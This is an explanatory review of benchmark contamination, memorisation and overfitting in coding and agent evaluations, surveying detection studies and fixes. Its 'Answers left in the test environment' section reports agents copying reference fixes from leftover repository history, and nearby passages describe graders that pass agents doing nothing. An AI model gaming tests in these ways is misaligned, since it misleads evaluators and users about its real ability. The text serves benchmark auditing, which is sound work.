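Language models learn from large amounts of public text and code, and most agent benchmarks are public, so a model may have seen a task or its answer in training. Researchers call this contamination. Developers seldom disclose their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer contamination from how a model behaves. SWE-bench Verified is likely to be contaminated because its tasks come from popular projects that programmers discuss widely online.

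### What a model may have seen

Seeing the task text beforehand helps least, because every agent receives it anyway. It matters mainly if the model has also memorized a related detail, such as which file contained the bug.

Having seen the reference solution helps a model most. A model that has memorized it can write the fix without finding the fault, and can also supply arbitrary details that the tests require, such as the function name get_annotation in the Pylint task.

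Release notes, documentation and later versions of the code can reveal a requirement without revealing the fix. This seems to be how GPT-5.2 passed the Django task that needs the unstated edit_only parameter. According to OpenAI, the model drew on knowledge of Django's release notes.

Keeping the benchmark's own files out of training would not prevent most of this. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, point out that model developers tend to train on recent copies of software projects, where a fix accepted years ago is now part of the code. More than 85% of the projects behind six common bug-fixing benchmarks appear in The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code, and more than half of the fixes were still present in the projects.

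Agents can also find answers during a test without having memorized them. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Aleithan and colleagues in which 32.67% of successful patches were for issues whose text or comments already contained the solution. The revised SWE-bench Pro stops agents from looking up fixes, but Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes are older than the models they tested, so memory could still help.

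### Asking a model to recite the answer

OpenAI's February 2026 probe used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each Verified task's ID, description, reference solution and tests. Over 15 turns, it could change its questions, the target model's standing instructions and the opening words of the target's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the target had produced. If the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

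OpenAI published one example for each model, and they are not equally convincing:

- Gemini received only a task's ID. It returned the old and new patterns that Django uses to check usernames, along with the line numbers of the change. An ID doesn't contain enough information to work this out.
- GPT-5.2 received part of a bug report about an unnecessary database query when a username is missing. Stopping early in that case is the obvious fix, but GPT-5.2 also included the reference solution's less obvious check for a missing password.
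- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. However, the fix had deleted that comment, so any agent attempting the task could read it in the unrepaired code. The quotation shows that the model had seen Astropy's code, but not necessarily the fix.

Accurate recitation is good evidence of exposure, but failure to recite is only weak evidence against it, because a model can use information that it can't reproduce on request. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence of exposure, or estimate how many points memory adds to a score. The same method found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete reference solution word for word.

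In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted the Verified tasks on which models showed signs of recall. They revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without showing it the code, while human experts checked its output for details it had not yet been given. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure probably overestimates contamination, because it includes tasks where the model only named an affected file or function, which a model can often guess.

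### Giving the model too little information

How often models can guess the right file is one of the things that Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, measured. They gave ten models an issue and the project's name, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. They repeated this with other tasks from SWE-bench, newer issues from the same projects, and issues from seven other popular Python projects. The paper's chart gives these results:

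| Source of the issues | OpenAI o3 | Average of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67.0% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63.5% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50.0% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 50.4% |

The models named the right file about half the time even outside the benchmark, so a correct guess doesn't prove contamination. Some issues mention the file, but the gap remained when Liang and colleagues removed those issues, with o3 scoring 70% on Verified and 47% on the other projects.

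The averages also suggest that knowing the twelve SWE-bench projects well is not the main explanation, because models scored almost the same on newer issues from those projects as on issues from other projects. OpenAI's removal of vague tasks from Verified can't explain much either, since models scored only 3.5 points lower on the other SWE-bench tasks. The older issues therefore had some other advantage. The models may have seen them more often in training, or the newer issues may have been harder to trace to a file. The paper's figures are not fully consistent, though. Its text gives a higher range for the newer issues (50% to 68%) than its chart does, and its abstract gives 53% as the best result on other projects, while the chart goes up to 56%.

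In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them. The models had the issue, the rest of the file and the functions' names, but no description of what each function should do. The researchers measured what share of five-token sequences matched the reference solution. For Claude 4 Opus, it was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects.

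They also checked whether each rewritten function was closer to the fixed or the faulty code. On Verified, the Claude models' versions were closer to the fixed code. On newer issues, six of the eight models tested wrote versions closer to the faulty code, as expected if the models had learned the project before the fix existed. These results are harder to explain by difficulty because they compare two versions of the same function, but the differences were only a few percentage points.

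Finally, Liang and colleagues gave models only the lines just before a change and asked them to continue. The models exactly reproduced at least one changed passage in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of Verified tasks. It is unclear how much of this is due to memorization, because some passages may be short enough to guess and the researchers reported no comparable figure for other projects.

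### Comparing older tasks with newer ones

A model can't have memorised a fix that nobody had written when its training data ended. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, use this to build a live benchmark, which keeps collecting new tasks from GitHub. They flag any result that includes issues older than the model's release. They ran every model in the same simple scaffold five times, and compared scores on Verified with scores on tasks from March and April 2025:

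| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 82% |

These drops may not come from memorisation alone, because such a comparison also changes the tasks, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out. Here the change is large, since people removed about two-thirds of the candidate tasks when they built Verified, while SWE-rebench selects its tasks automatically. Badertdinov and colleagues say that some SWE-rebench tasks may be badly described or impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower scores.

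Comparing two models on both sets partly avoids this problem, since both models face the same change in difficulty. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 beat the December version by 4.5 points on Verified but trailed it by 0.6 on the new tasks. More memorisation in the later version would produce this pattern, but chance could too, because the published percentages imply only about 105 new tasks, too few to detect a real improvement of two or three points.

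The researchers also compared tasks from January with tasks from March and April collected the same way. GPT-4.1's score fell from 31.1% to 26.7%, while the other twelve models gained about one point on average. With roughly 100 tasks in each group, the standard error of GPT-4.1's drop is about 6 points, so the drop isn't reliable evidence of contamination either.

New tasks can also show whether familiarity with a project helps an agent even when it probably hasn't seen the fix. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), the best agent solved 22.96% of recent issues from SWE-bench's original projects and 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. The gap could come from familiarity with the original projects or from scaffolds that developers had tuned on SWE-bench.

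### Rewriting the task

Chen and colleagues kept the same tasks but changed how they looked. They renamed the project's files, classes and functions, so Django's QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite. They also reworded the issue, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code around the fault without changing its behavior. Their software restored the original names in the agent's work before running the usual tests.

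| Model | Original | Rewritten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

Gemini's larger drop is not comparable with the others, because the researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall.

Most of the drop in scores came from the new names, which lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4 points on their own. Rewording the issue lowered scores by at most 2.0 points, and rewriting the nearby code by at most 2.8. This suggests that familiarity with the projects helped the models more than recognising the issue did. In one Django task, the agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same fix both times.

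Knowing where things are in Django is a real skill, which experienced Django programmers also have. A team that works on Django has no reason to subtract this advantage from an agent's score, but a company with private code does, because its agent won't have seen that code in training. Even for that company, the rewritten score may be too low, since "LedgerSuite" is a misleading name for a set of query results and would slow anyone down.

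To check whether rewriting simply makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks that people had created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both before and after. If its score had fallen by the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could hide a drop that small. The number of actions the model took is more informative. Rewriting increased it by 76% on Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks, so the model had evidently been relying on familiar names much more on Verified.

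Having seen the answers does not always raise a model's score. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, in its training data. Researchers then altered 100 of the questions so that the right answers changed. Claude Mythos Preview and two competing models scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals. The altered questions may have been slightly easier, but the result gives no sign that memorised answers had raised the original scores.

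### Removing tasks that a model may remember

Anthropic used a different method for software in its system card for Mythos Preview, its report of the model's test results. A Claude model compared each patch with the reference solution and estimated the probability that the patch was recalled from memory. It looked for signs such as identical comments, or identical code where other approaches were possible. A simpler program also searched for copied comments. If either check flagged any model's attempt at a task, Anthropic removed that task for all the models.

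At the main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in Verified, Pro and the multilingual version of SWE-bench. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 had ranged from 9.5 points on the multilingual set to 24.4 on Pro, and it shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement. That is a fair conclusion about copied fixes, but the checks could easily miss subtler help, such as the recalled requirement in the edit_only case.

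One of its examples shows why copying is hard to interpret. Mythos Preview worked out a solution, built and tested it, then at the end seemed to recall the reference solution and reproduced its exact helper functions. The patch looked memorised, but the model might have passed with its own version.

The opposite error is also possible. Wu and colleagues explain that a model can remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently, or arrive at the reference solution because it is the natural one. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark, found that agents' successful patches differed too much from the reference solutions to be word-for-word recall, but the agents could still have remembered the ideas behind the fixes. *Cross-Context Verification* treats it as a sign of memory when a model gives the same solution in separate sessions, but a simple bug with one natural fix would produce the same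 pattern.

Wu and colleagues therefore ignore the submitted patches. They first test whether a model has seen a project, using snippets that recur in the project but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. The model receives the start of each snippet and has to complete it exactly. If it completes k out of n, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is:

p = Σ C(n, i) × P₀^i × (1 − P₀)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n

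P₀ is the chance that a model exactly completes a snippet from a project it has not seen. If P₀ is 10%, the model would exactly complete 7 out of 20 snippets by luck only about 0.2% of the time. The researchers then check whether the fix was still in the project's code just before the model's training cutoff. They count a task as contaminated if the model has seen the project and the fix was still there. On three open models with known training data, this method ranked a contaminated task above a clean one about 90% of the time.

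Removing contaminated tasks lowered most models' scores on medium-difficulty tasks by more than 20% of their original value, for example from 50% to below 40%. The paper also reports that the effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, and suggests that newer models generalise better. However, many of the "clean" tasks are ones whose fixes the projects later replaced. Code that programmers had to rework may be harder to fix, in which case scores would fall even without memorisation.

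### The same problem in other domains

These methods could also work outside software. A database version of the file-naming test would ask a model to write a query without showing it the table and column names. If the model got unusual names right, it would probably have seen the database or the reference query. This test would be useful for Spider 2.0 and for BIRD's development questions, whose reference answers are public.

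Many answers on live websites change too often for memory to help, but some WebVoyager tasks ask for facts that a model may already know. Running those tasks without a browser would show how many it can answer from memory. In games, a model that relies on memory is often recalling a guide to the game rather than a solution to the specific task.

### How many points memory adds

None of these studies directly measures how much a leading agent's score would fall if it had never seen the answers. The rewriting experiment comes closest. Models lost 6 to 11 points on all of Verified, but part of that drop came from confusing new names and the loss of useful knowledge about the projects. Anthropic's filter gives a rough upper limit for visible copying. If Mythos Preview had passed every flagged task purely from memory, its score without that memory would have been at most 8 to 15 points lower.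 GPT-5.2's 31 passes on tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible account for 6.2 points, but some may have come from good guesses, and memory may also have helped on other tasks.

Older research found larger effects on simpler tests. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Performance differed by 32% to 62.5% between the exercises most and least similar to the training data. The most familiar exercises are probably also the most routine, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

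Memory probably adds between a few points and the low teens to recent models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. That is far too little to explain the rise in the best reported scores from 33.2% in 2024 to 97.0% in 2026. But it is enough to affect the order of the leading agents if some remember more than others, because their scores are often only a point or two apart. For example, in Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4-mini was 2.2 points ahead of GPT-5.1 on the original tasks and 0.6 points behind on the rewritten ones. Both gaps could be due to chance, but the same experiment left DeepSeek-V4-Flash more than 25 points ahead of both models.

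## Can a score rise without a gain in general ability?

A score can overstate an agent's ability if the agent has memorised fixes or takes shortcuts. Developers may also tune an agent to a benchmark's tasks, so that it improves on those tasks and no others.

### Passing by doing nothing

τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, puts an agent in the role of a customer service clerk for an airline or a shop. Some customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader passes these tasks if the database is the same at the end as at the start. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that returns nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Impossible requests make up 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that never does anything scores 38%. An agent that ran on GPT-4o scored 35%. In *Establishing Best Practices in Building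 Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, slides for a talk on the audit, Zhu gives the same 35% for an agent that ran on o3-mini-high.

The agent with the lower score was almost certainly more useful. If the GPT-4o agent refused half of the impossible requests, it earned 19 points from them, and its other 16 points came from completing about a quarter of the possible tasks. The empty agent completed none of the possible tasks. Refusing properly is a real skill, and the benchmark would no longer measure it if the impossible tasks were deleted. Reporting the two groups separately would be enough to expose the empty agent, which would score 100% on the impossible tasks and 0% on the possible ones.

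The same audit of ten benchmarks also covered some outside the four domains. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, checked programs on too narrow a range of inputs. When Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs from an earlier study, they found that it had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, did not fully separate agents from the tests, so an agent could score 100% without finishing any job. Zhu and colleagues do not claim that any ranked agent did this. Repairs based on the audit's checklist removed an overestimate of 33 points from CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Eight of the ten benchmarks had unacknowledged design weaknesses.

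In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) later audited ten popular agent benchmarks and found 219 flaws that could let agents score without doing the tasks.

### Answers left in the test environment

In May 2026, Datacurve reported that some agents had looked up the accepted fixes for SWE-Bench Pro tasks and copied them. The fixes were in the later project history, which had been left in the benchmark's environments. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 did this in more than 12% of the attempts that Datacurve reviewed. Copying accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models did it about 1% of the time, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not do it in any of the attempts reviewed. Datacurve used a language model to judge roughly 90 attempts per model.

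An agent may copy an answer that it could have worked out itself, so these percentages don't show how many passes depended on copying. Rerunning the models without the later history gives a better estimate. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs did this on Pro in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, losing about 12% of its passes, or half the share that Datacurve had flagged. Some of the gap between the two shares may be chance, because Datacurve's 25% represents only about 11 passes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.7 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.3, while the other models' scores hardly changed.

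Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found the same problem in the multilingual version of SWE-bench. After they removed the later history, none of eight models scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points and Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0.

Whether this counts as cheating depends partly on the instructions. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that read in a bug report that an old bug had returned, then looked for the original fix. The paper attributes the problem to the environment, because a human developer would also look for the earlier fix. That seems right when nothing forbids the lookup, but passing this way is still no evidence that the agent can repair code.

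Evaluators responded in different ways:

- CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, hid the history until grading, blocked access to GitHub and published its repaired copy of Pro. It warned that the official copies might still have the fault.
- Epoch AI removes all history after the original issue on SWE-bench Verified and allows no network access.
- *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) forbids agents to consult the history. If a scaffold can't enforce this, the study marks any successful run that did so as a failure.

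Removing only the later changes is the fairest of these. Developers often read earlier changes to learn why code looks as it does, and an agent that does the same shouldn't fail automatically. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), a revision of its own benchmark, takes this approach and grades each patch in a separate, clean environment. The order of the top models stayed the same, and most scores moved by only a few points. Datacurve had also searched the original projects and found no fixes that agents could have copied in the first version.

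### How repeated tuning fits an agent to its test

Developers usually improve an agent by running it on a benchmark, changing it in response to the failures, and keeping the changes that raise the score. Suppose an agent in the online shop keeps cancelling the earlier of two duplicate orders instead of the later one. A developer could tell it to compare the dates, which would help in any shop, or tell it that the later order is always at the top of the list, which may be true only in this one. Both changes would raise the score by the same amount, so the developer couldn't tell from the score which one would help in other shops.

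Tools and limits can fit a benchmark in the same way. A limit of 15 actions may be enough for every task in the benchmark but too low for longer jobs. Gupta and colleagues found that removing the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by roughly 5% to 10%. Developers can therefore raise an agent's score there by tuning it to finish quickly, even though the extra speed would matter little to a user who is willing to wait.

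Even changes that do nothing can appear to help. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of an agent, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be 3.7 points above the agent's true level. Rerunning the winner on the same tasks would remove this error, but it wouldn't detect the instruction about the top of the list, because that instruction works every time on those tasks.

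Some adaptation to a benchmark is legitimate. Zheng and colleagues connected the same model and scaffold to their benchmark in two ways. With a minimal connection, the agent scored 19.3%, mainly because the grader couldn't apply 69% of its patches. A full connection raised the score to 71.2% without changing the model's ability, and the higher score is the more accurate one.

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested how well tuning carries over to new tasks. They gave three automatic tools the same budget to improve a GPT-5.5 agent on some hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, then tested each tuned agent on a larger set that included new tasks.

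| Agent | Tasks used for tuning | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 62.5% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% |

GEPA, which rewrites the agent's prompt after studying its failures, improved the agent on the tuning tasks but left it slightly worse than the untuned agent on the larger set. The scores alone are weak evidence of overfitting. They appear to come from 12 tuning tasks and 22 tasks in all, with two attempts at each, so GEPA's agent finished only one pass behind the untuned one. The prompt is better evidence because it grew from 5 lines to 103, and the new text consisted of lessons named after particular tasks.

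Meta Harness made general repairs, such as detecting more reliably when a command had finished, and its agent did better on the larger set. RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks something the agent could already do. It came first at every stage, but its developer, RELAI, ran the study. The sample is also far too small to rank the three tools.

### What a benchmark should hold out

Overfitting was easier to spot in 2024, when developers still wrote many rules by hand. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) warned that overfitting was a more serious problem for agents than contamination, because a developer can program knowledge of the test directly into an agent. Many agent benchmarks had only a few hundred tasks, so an agent could in principle score 100% by looking up stored answers.

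Their remedy was to hold out tasks that developers can't see, and to make these differ more from the public ones the more general the claim is. They sorted 17 benchmarks into four levels of generality:

| What the benchmark is meant to test | What it should hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of task in fixed conditions | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
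| One kind of task in changing conditions | Examples from different conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as the web | Whole kinds of task | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set, even counting those whose makers only planned one. Seven had no held-out set and no stated plan to add one. The researchers often had to guess which level a benchmark was aiming for, so the entries for individual benchmarks are less certain than the overall finding.

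Kapoor and colleagues' main example was STeP, which then led the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8%, more than 10 points ahead of the next agent. STeP's developers had written rules for the tasks on WebArena's sites. For instance, the agent opened a user's profile on the forum by adding a fixed ending to the site's address. Kapoor and colleagues argued that such rules would fail if a site changed, and that small risks would add up when a task needed dozens of rules. The second argument is weaker, because the risks aren't independent. A change of address would break one rule every time but wouldn't affect the others.

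STeP's developers instead aimed to combine rules for tasks known in advance, which may be what a company wants in an agent for its own shop. The 35.8% score is misleading only if read as a measure of how the agent would do on other websites. Kapoor and colleagues therefore hold benchmark makers responsible for preventing shortcuts, because designing one sound benchmark is easier than inspecting every agent.

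Practice has improved since then. SWE-Bench Pro and ARC-AGI-3, for example, keep most of their tasks private. Kapoor and Stroebl built a general scaffold and ran it on three benchmarks alongside benchmark-specific scaffolds. They also used language models to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, which led them to discard a τ-bench scaffold because of leaked data.

Some researchers now hold out more than individual tasks. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing web agents on sites that weren't used in training. *To Optimize or Not to Optimize* (2026) holds out entire benchmarks when it tests rules for changing an agent's input. But most scores that developers advertise still come from public tasks, including those on Pro.

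### Comparing the gain on public and held-out tasks

The simplest test of overfitting is to measure an agent before and after tuning, on both public and held-out tasks. Suppose the makers of the online shop have 200 public tasks, 200 private tasks on the same shop and 200 private tasks on a second shop with different software. A developer tunes an agent on the public tasks for a month, with these results:

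| Tasks | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, same shop | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Private, same shop | 58% | 68% | 10 points |
| Private, second shop | 54% | 57% | 3 points |

The gains matter more than the final scores, because the second shop was harder to begin with and a lower score there doesn't prove overfitting. Taken at face value, 5 of the 15 points gained came from fitting the public tasks, 7 from learning the shop and 3 from getting better at online shops in general. The agent improved by 10 points for the company that owns the first shop, but hardly at all for a company with another shop.

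Such a breakdown needs many tasks. If tuning changes the result on one task in five, each gain has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two gains has a standard error of about 4.3 points. The drop from 15 points to 3 is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the drop from 15 to 10 could be, and so could the whole gain on the second shop.

A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer checks the private scores each week and keeps the version that scores best, the developer is tuning to the private tasks, even though nobody outside the benchmark team has read them.

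### Training on tasks that resemble the test

Developers can also adapt the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts thousands of practice tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior led to a pass. In imitation training, the model learns from records of successful attempts. Many developers of coding models build the practice tasks the same way SWE-bench was built, from real projects and their tests.

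Whether this training teaches the skill or only how to pass the test depends largely on how varied the practice is. If every practice shop has the same menus, a model can learn where the cancel button is, but if the menus differ, it has to learn how to find the button, which will help in a shop it has never visited. Training that resembles a benchmark is not a fault in itself, since a good benchmark resembles real work. The training has taught the skill if the gain remains when the layout, the required format and the grader all change.

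In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested seven public models that other teams had trained on records of agents repairing code. That training had raised the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 13 to 33 points. The researchers, most of them at JetBrains, gave the models three other kinds of task from Django, the project that supplies 46% of Verified's tasks: writing a missing function, finishing a half-written one and repairing a broken one. They also tested the models on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

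In 18 of the 28 comparisons, a trained model did worse than the model it started from. Six of the seven models became slightly better at writing a whole function, but six became worse at finishing one and six at repair. The largest losses came partly from failures to follow instructions, and many of the smaller changes could be due to chance because each model attempted each task only once.

The study also ran its tests without a scaffold, so models trained to work in many steps had to answer in one. It is good evidence that a model can improve greatly on SWE-bench without getting better at programming in general, but weaker evidence about other multi-step work with tools. Shibaev and colleagues accept that leading models, which developers train on much broader material, have improved across many kinds of programming.

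The method of training may matter as much as the tasks. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning in artificial environments, using one scaffold, then tested them with others. On a separate benchmark, MLE-Dojo, its 30-billion-parameter model produced valid submissions 83.9% of the time in an unfamiliar scaffold, compared with 17.7% for a version trained by imitation. Valid submissions aren't necessarily good, but the model trained by reinforcement learning also scored higher on the measures of quality than it had before that training, in every combination of scaffold and benchmark.

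### Gains that carried over

Gupta and colleagues ran models from seven families in a single scaffold that wasn't tuned for particular tasks, and matched or beat 61 of 66 published scores on four software and command-line benchmarks. Four of the five shortfalls were on SWE-Bench Pro. If the leading models' published scores had depended on scaffolds tuned for each benchmark, the models should have scored lower in a general one. The results are therefore strong evidence against heavy scaffold overfitting by the leading developers. They don't rule out overfitting in the models themselves, because all four benchmarks were public and the models may have trained on similar tasks. The scaffold also made small adjustments for each model family, such as offering GPT models an editing format suited to them.

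*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's report, likewise finds that the model's ability as an agent carries over between scaffolds with different prompts and tools. The report attributes this to varied training environments, which is plausible, but comparing scaffolds can't show the cause. Other models depend more on a familiar scaffold. CAIS measured GPT-5.4-nano at 37.4% on Pro in a plain command-line scaffold and 52.1% in Codex, the model developer's own product.

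Testing agents on new tasks is a more direct check. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested three agents on 41 kinds of electrical engineering problem, with one public case and one newly generated private case of each. Every agent scored at least as high on the private cases as on the public ones. Codex got perfect scores on 38 public cases and 40 private ones. The agents therefore hadn't just fitted the public cases. But the private cases were new versions of the same 41 problems and may have been slightly easier, so the result is little evidence of how well the agents would do on other engineering work.

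Differences between scaffolds also seem to affect scores more than rankings. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used results on a subset of tasks to predict results on the whole benchmark, across eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. When the scaffold changed, predictions of exact scores became much worse, but predictions of rankings remained reliable. This is reassuring for comparisons between strong and weak agents, but less so for comparisons among the leaders, whose scores are often very close.

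## Do scores in one domain say anything about another?

An agent's gains on one set of software tasks can carry over to new software tasks without predicting how well it uses websites. Many leaderboards still average scores from several domains. An agent that scores 80% on coding and 40% on web tasks then gets the same average as one that scores 60% on both. If both benchmarks measure the same ability, the average is the best estimate of it, and the differences between the agents' scores on each benchmark are mostly noise. If they measure separate abilities, the average hides which agent is better at the tasks a buyer cares about, and the ranking depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the leaderboard includes.

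### How tests of one ability should agree

Psychologists check this with correlations between tests. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability rank people in a similar order. Discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities agree less. Suppose researchers rank 50 agents on two coding and two web benchmarks. In each domain, one benchmark checks results with a program and the other uses a language model as a judge. These are the correlations, where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relationship:

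| | Coding, program | Coding, judge | Web, program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, judge | 0.80 | | |
| Web, program | 0.40 | 0.35 | |
| Web, judge | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The two coding benchmarks correlate at 0.80 and the two web benchmarks at 0.75, which is convergent validity. Most correlations between domains are much lower, which is discriminant validity. If every correlation in the table were about 0.8, there would be no evidence that coding and web use are separate abilities. The exception is the 0.60 correlation between the two benchmarks that use model judges. Perhaps the judges give higher scores to agents that write confident reports, in which case part of each score measures writing.

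### Two large studies without agents

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Of these benchmarks, 17 tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested safety properties such as bias. They included only tasks that a model answers in a single turn, so none was an agent benchmark. The team grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, dropped eight with unreliable rankings, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

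Scores on the capability benchmarks generally correlated with each other, whether or not the benchmarks were meant to measure the same thing. Scores on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark typically correlated about as strongly as scores on two reasoning benchmarks. Summarisation was the only exception.

The researchers also tested whether two separate ability estimates predicted a model's answers better than one shared estimate. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using separate estimates for reasoning and knowledge improved accuracy by only 0.011, less than the 0.016 improvement for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. The improvement was 0.062 for refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, so the method can detect a large difference.

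Scoring format mattered too. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). This evidence is limited because the judge-scored benchmarks in this group all test refusal. The only other refusal benchmark uses multiple choice, and its ranking did resemble those of other multiple-choice tests.

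*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) covered many more models but a narrower range of tasks. It used scores from 4,395 open models on 19 multiple-choice parts of BIG-Bench Hard, and did not include agent benchmarks either. Correlations between pairs of tasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Kearns cites similar averages from earlier work, including 0.73 in a study by Ilić and Gignac, who attributed about two-thirds of the variation in scores to an "Artificial General Ability".

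Kearns argues that this general ability is mostly a stand-in for model size. The evidence comes from factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations. In the standard version, one factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. When Kearns let model size influence the factors and let scores follow an S-shaped curve, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%.

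The results only partly support the argument. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48, and size accounted for less than half of the variation in the dominant factor. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve without size, the factors split in almost the same way (41% and 37%), so the curve probably caused the split. Kearns's model predicted scores on held-out tasks slightly better than a rival method, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

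### Agents across four domains

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard of Kapoor and Stroebl comes closer to answering the question for agents. It ran nine models on nine benchmarks in software, web navigation, science and customer service. Previously, only two of these benchmarks had scores for at least four of the models in the same scaffold, which made results hard to compare across domains. The leaderboard includes no games or text-to-SQL benchmarks, although its customer service tasks involve database queries.

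Scaffolds had different effects in different domains. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a specialised scaffold beat a general one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research from its code, a specialised scaffold won 9 of 12. On web tasks, Claude models did better in the Browser Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so neither scaffold gives a neutral ranking of models.

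The best value for money also varied by benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the most accurate models for its cost on seven benchmarks, GPT-5 on four and DeepSeek R1 on none. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning did not raise accuracy, though the "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens.

Nine models are too few to measure how closely scores in different domains correlate. If two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.6 across nine independent models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.9.

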